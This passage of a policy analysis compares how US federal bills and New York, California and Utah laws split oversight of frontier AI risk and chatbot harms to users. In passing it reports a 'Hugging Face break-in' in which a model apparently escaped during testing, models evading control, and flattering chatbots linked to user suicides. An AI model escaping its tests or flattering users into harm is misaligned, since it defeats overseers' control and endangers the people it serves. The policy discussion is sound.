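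The institute's remit covers both "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and training, and "downstream" harms to people. The same staff can therefore study a chatbot's flattery and its skill at cyberattacks, while the commissioner handles complaints. This arrangement puts the shared testing centre into practice and protects evaluators from casework better than Canada's commission would. Its weakness is the usual one, that no Australian regulator has a specific power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

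Whether the arrangement works for consumers will depend on how often the two bodies draw on each other's work. The commissioner can use notices to obtain companies' own accounts of their safeguards, and the institute has the skills to verify them. A public record of those checks would be useful evidence for Canada's MPs.

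## How American bills and state laws divide the work

Most of the leading bills in the US Congress would split the work, as Australia does. They would assign frontier risk to a commerce or security department and leave injuries to chatbot users to the FTC, the Justice Department and the states. None would create a combined regulator, though a Senate draft and a few state measures address both kinds of harm in one text.

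| Bill | Harm | Agency | Main powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Commerce | Write rules, license outside reviewers, suspend a model | Introduced July 23 |
| Representative Trahan's revision | The same, plus AI that helps build new AI | Commerce, through an Office of AI Security | The same, with wider incident reporting | Outline of November 19, no bill text |
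| American AI Security Act | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Commerce and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Review models before release | Introduced November 10, in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Loss of control and other severe incidents | Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced July 23, in committee |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Chatbots that sexualise, harm or befriend minors | Justice Department and state attorneys general | Criminal and civil penalties | Cleared committee, on the Senate calendar since May |
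| Kids Online Safety Act (S. 1748) | Harm to minors on online platforms | FTC and the states | Enforce a duty of care | Cleared committee, blocked in October |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Both | FTC for chatbots, Energy for advanced models | Write safeguards; test models | Discussion draft |

The split partly reflects how Congress divides jurisdiction among its committees. The Kill Switch Act is before the House Homeland Security Committee and would empower the Department of Homeland Security. The GUARD Act came through the Senate Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department, and the Kids Online Safety Act came through the Commerce Committee, which oversees the FTC. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.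 The split is therefore weak evidence that legislators have considered a combined regulator and rejected it. Several committees would have to share control of a bill to create one.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most detailed of the frontier bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evades control.

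The words "single incident" exclude most consumer harms. If a flattering chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, they would probably count as 60 separate incidents.

Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for an independent audit every year. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a private reviewer licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office, these reviewers could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding.

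The bill would require each order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and would let the developer demand a quick hearing and then go to court. Anthropic had few of these protections in June. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Commerce Secretary who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals, might still be able to use export controls.

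The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and its definition of a frontier model includes models that aren't for sale.

The bill would connect to consumer protection through state attorneys general, who could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also leave state laws protecting minors in place. Iowa's attorney general, for example, could read OpenAI's incident reports while suing the company over its chatbot. Congress should specify whether those reports can be used in consumer cases, because companies may be less candid if their reports can be used against them.

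### One sentence for a new office

The bill relies on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but critics object that it barely creates the job. The post appears only in a one-sentence definition, which lets the Secretary of Commerce choose who fills it, whereas the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, this official would have to set minimum standards for developers' safety plans, write the licensing rules for reviewers and define which changes to a model require a new risk assessment. The office would also receive incident reports and decide whether each reviewer's tests are good enough. The bill does not authorise a budget for the office or let it pay engineers above normal civil-service rates, and it gives the office only a narrow power to charge fees.

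Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, was more generous. It would have formally established the existing testing centre, CAISI, with a director and a list of duties, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Representative Trahan's office. FedScoop reported that the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, so the new office might have to compete with it for the same few evaluators.

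The criticism is fair, though Congress could fix much of the problem in a spending bill. The office would also need fewer testers than an agency that evaluates every model itself, because developers would pay private reviewers to do much of that work. But officials who can't run a test will struggle to tell whether a reviewer's test is any good, and developers choose and pay the reviewers.

Many AI policy groups still support the bill. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements compiled by Representative Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, also praised it but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Those replacements could take a while, given the office's lack of funding and 180-day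 deadline.

Trahan's November revision includes an Office of AI Security, which would answer part of the criticism if the final text gives it money and hiring powers. The revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require audits and disclosures when a developer lets AI do most of the work of building its next models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

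### NSA reviews and a shutdown power

The American AI Security Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.) and Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.), would require the NSA to examine each covered model before release, under rules written by the Commerce Department. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before launching. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could launch anyway, MeriTalk reports.

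This last rule would make understaffing at the NSA dangerous, because a model could reach the public before anyone had finished checking it. The agency has cleared staff who understand cyberattacks, but it both breaks into foreign computer systems and helps protect American ones. A model that finds software flaws quickly would help with the first job and threaten the second. The reviews would focus on cyber threats and weapons, so loss of control could receive less attention.

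The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, deals with AI incidents after they occur. It would require companies to report covered incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide many of the details, including which companies and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

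Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not cover that incident. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. The July break-in began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

The bill might cover some consumer harms. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* gives the triggers for an emergency shutdown as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. If Homeland Security could add up deaths across many users, a chatbot that encouraged suicide might meet the second trigger. A shutdown would be a strange way to regulate such a product, but the department would face pressure to order one after a widely reported series of deaths.

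If Congress passed all three bills, OpenAI would report incidents to two departments and submit its models to the NSA. Homeland Security's shutdown power would also conflict with the FRONTIER Act's rule that only Commerce's emergency orders can restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress may need to decide which agency is in charge of frontier AI before it considers merging that agency with a consumer regulator.

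### Chatbot bills for minors

Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots had sexually explicit conversations with minors or urged them to harm themselves. The US attorney general and the states would enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

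The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on April 30. Senator Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. The fire-alarm model of oversight predicts this kind of pressure. The frontier bills have not moved as far, but they are also newer.

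Despite sympathy for new children's online safety measures, Congress has not enacted them. The House approved a package of such measures, the KIDS Act, by 266 votes to 117 on June 29. Unlike the House package, the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act includes a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to design features that do not harm minors. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote on the Senate bill in October, arguing that the duty would push platforms to restrict lawful speech. The Senate bill's main sponsors reject the House version because it omits the duty. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four proposals in August, including chatbot measures.

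This dispute gives supporters of frontier safety a practical reason to keep their bills separate. A combined bill would gain the parents' support but could get stuck in the argument over speech.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a single law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that would cover chatbots, frontier models, copyright, jobs and the electricity bills of data centres.

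An early version of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would have divided AI safety among at least four agencies. According to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Blackburn's office, the FTC would have set minimum safeguards for AI products. Large frontier developers would have reported to Homeland Security on catastrophic risk, and their employees could have reported safety incidents to it anonymously. The Energy Department would have run compulsory tests, while a new institute inside NIST would have carried out unclassified evaluations. A company whose model escaped during a test might have had to deal with three of these agencies.

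*The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, the nearly 300-page U.S. Senate text that Blackburn released in March 2026, is simpler. It keeps chatbots under the FTC and advanced models under the Energy Department, but drops the separate part on reporting catastrophic risk to Homeland Security. CAISI replaces the proposed NIST institute.

The chatbot part would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The FTC would write rules on minimum safeguards, and state attorneys general could sue too. This duty fits the GPT-4o cases better than a law on false advertising, because a plaintiff wouldn't need to prove that the company lied. It protects only users, so a pensioner defrauded with a cloned voice would have to rely on another part of the bill or another law.

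The frontier part would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and give it whatever it needed, possibly including the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Evaluators would have far more access than CAISI has today. Developers who refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million a day.

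However, the ban applies only to companies that don't cooperate, so a developer could take part, receive a report that its model was extremely dangerous, and release it anyway without breaking this part of the law. The programme would collect evidence and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences or a new agency. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Blackburn has therefore postponed choosing a frontier regulator until the tests produce some results. This is reasonable if the next year is uneventful, but if a test produced a bad result in the first month, Energy officials would have no power to act on it.

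The draft's definitions also make the two agencies' work overlap. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system departs from rules set by its designers. If a chatbot flattered users after its developer had told it not to, Energy evaluators could study that as a loss of control while the FTC investigated it as a consumer injury. The evaluators would send their reports to the developer and their recommendations to Congress, but they would have no duty to send anything to the FTC. An amendment could require them to send the FTC a summary whenever they found a likely harm to users in testing.

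*Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026) still called the bill a discussion draft in September. Blackburn wrote that a bipartisan group of senators was working on legislation about catastrophic risks, so the frontier AI provisions may end up in a separate bill.

### New York's frontier office

New York will soon try something closer to a combined agency. Its RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will receive their filings, write rules and publish an annual report. The office does not have to test models and has no power to approve them before release.

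The department already combines two missions, much as Britain's FSA did. It checks the soundness of financial firms, and it also handles their customers' complaints and investigates financial fraud. The state created it in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments. Since 2017 the department has required the firms it supervises to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, so it also has useful experience with incident reports.

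But the department's consumer cases involve banks and insurers. The Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a separate law on October 28 that bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" chatbot behaviour with children and that the state attorney general will enforce. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* says the banned behaviour includes flattery and sycophancy, which the law doesn't define. The attorney general also has to sue developers that violate the RAISE Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

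Both laws take effect on the same day. The attorney general's office will therefore have to split its lawyers between chatbot cases and frontier cases, while the department's leaders will have to split their attention between the frontier office, banking and insurance. New York isn't required to do technical evaluation, so neither situation will fully test whether consumer cases crowd it out.

The state can charge frontier developers for the office's costs, which should help protect it from state budget cuts. But industry fees also funded the FSA, and it still neglected banks. Less than a month before the law takes effect, no budget or staff count for the office seems to be public. The department's examiners know how to read a bank's accounts, but few are likely to know how to judge a developer's evidence that its model cannot escape from a test.

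Hiring records will show the first signs of protection. The office needs at least a few people who have built or tested advanced models, and its head should be able to hire them without competing against requests for more bank examiners. The department should publish how much it collects from developers and how much of that money it spends on AI work. It should also record how long officials take to read each incident report and how often they ask the developer follow-up questions.

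The department's next crisis outside AI will be a better test. In March 2023 it closed Signature Bank, a large New York lender, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. If a similar failure happens in 2027 or 2028, researchers should check whether the frontier office's staff moved to banking work and whether the office took longer to reply to developers. The office should start recording staff assignments and response times in January so that researchers can make this comparison.

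### California and Utah

Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, one office collects information and another enforces the law. Since January 2026, developers have had to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The emergency office, which plans for earthquakes and wildfires, is used to receiving warnings and passing them on quickly, and it has no consumer cases to distract it. But evaluating AI models is far from its normal work, and it cannot fine anyone. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is physically injured, a much narrower definition than the FRONTIER Act's. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI might not have had to report it to the state on that ground. Attorney General Rob Bonta's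 lawsuit over the break-in relies on older, more general laws.

Bonta's office also handles chatbots and deepfakes, so California, like New York, relies on its attorney general for both kinds of harm. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier chatbot bill, signed one that requires developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about them and submit to an independent audit. The law brings a method from frontier oversight into consumer law without a combined agency, since auditors who check chatbots before children are hurt do some of the work of frontier evaluators.

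Utah came closest to giving one office both jobs. HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish a public safety plan, plus a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". The administration has opposed many state AI laws, so the bill's failure is little evidence of whether combining the two jobs is a good idea.

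Its author, Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat in the state senate and could try again. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block much of the frontier half of such a bill but not the child-protection half. It would also override much of the New York and California frontier laws but leave their chatbot laws in place. Trahan's revision would let states keep stricter frontier rules, so they could still experiment with a combined office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, so there are many places that might try one.

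### Sunstein's commission and the federal task force

Cass Sunstein, the Harvard law professor who wants an AI Regulatory Commission, has not decided how much it should cover. He would give it power to investigate companies, write rules, demand regular reports, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether it should license anyone. He justifies the commission by citing "current risks" and growing public concern, which could include both chatbots that harm teenagers and biological weapons.

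His comparisons include both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tries to prevent rare disasters, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects borrowers, so they don't settle the matter either. He suggests consulting the secretaries of defense and state and the White House budget director, so he may have been thinking mainly of security. Congress could use his list of powers for either a combined regulator or a separate frontier body, but it would have to write the mandate itself.

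The leaders of the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force include intelligence officials and the FTC chairman. It is a temporary task force with no regulatory powers of its own, so it is not a model for a combined agency. If its report recommends how the FTC and the security agencies should share evidence about the same AI incident, Congress could use that recommendation however it divides the work.
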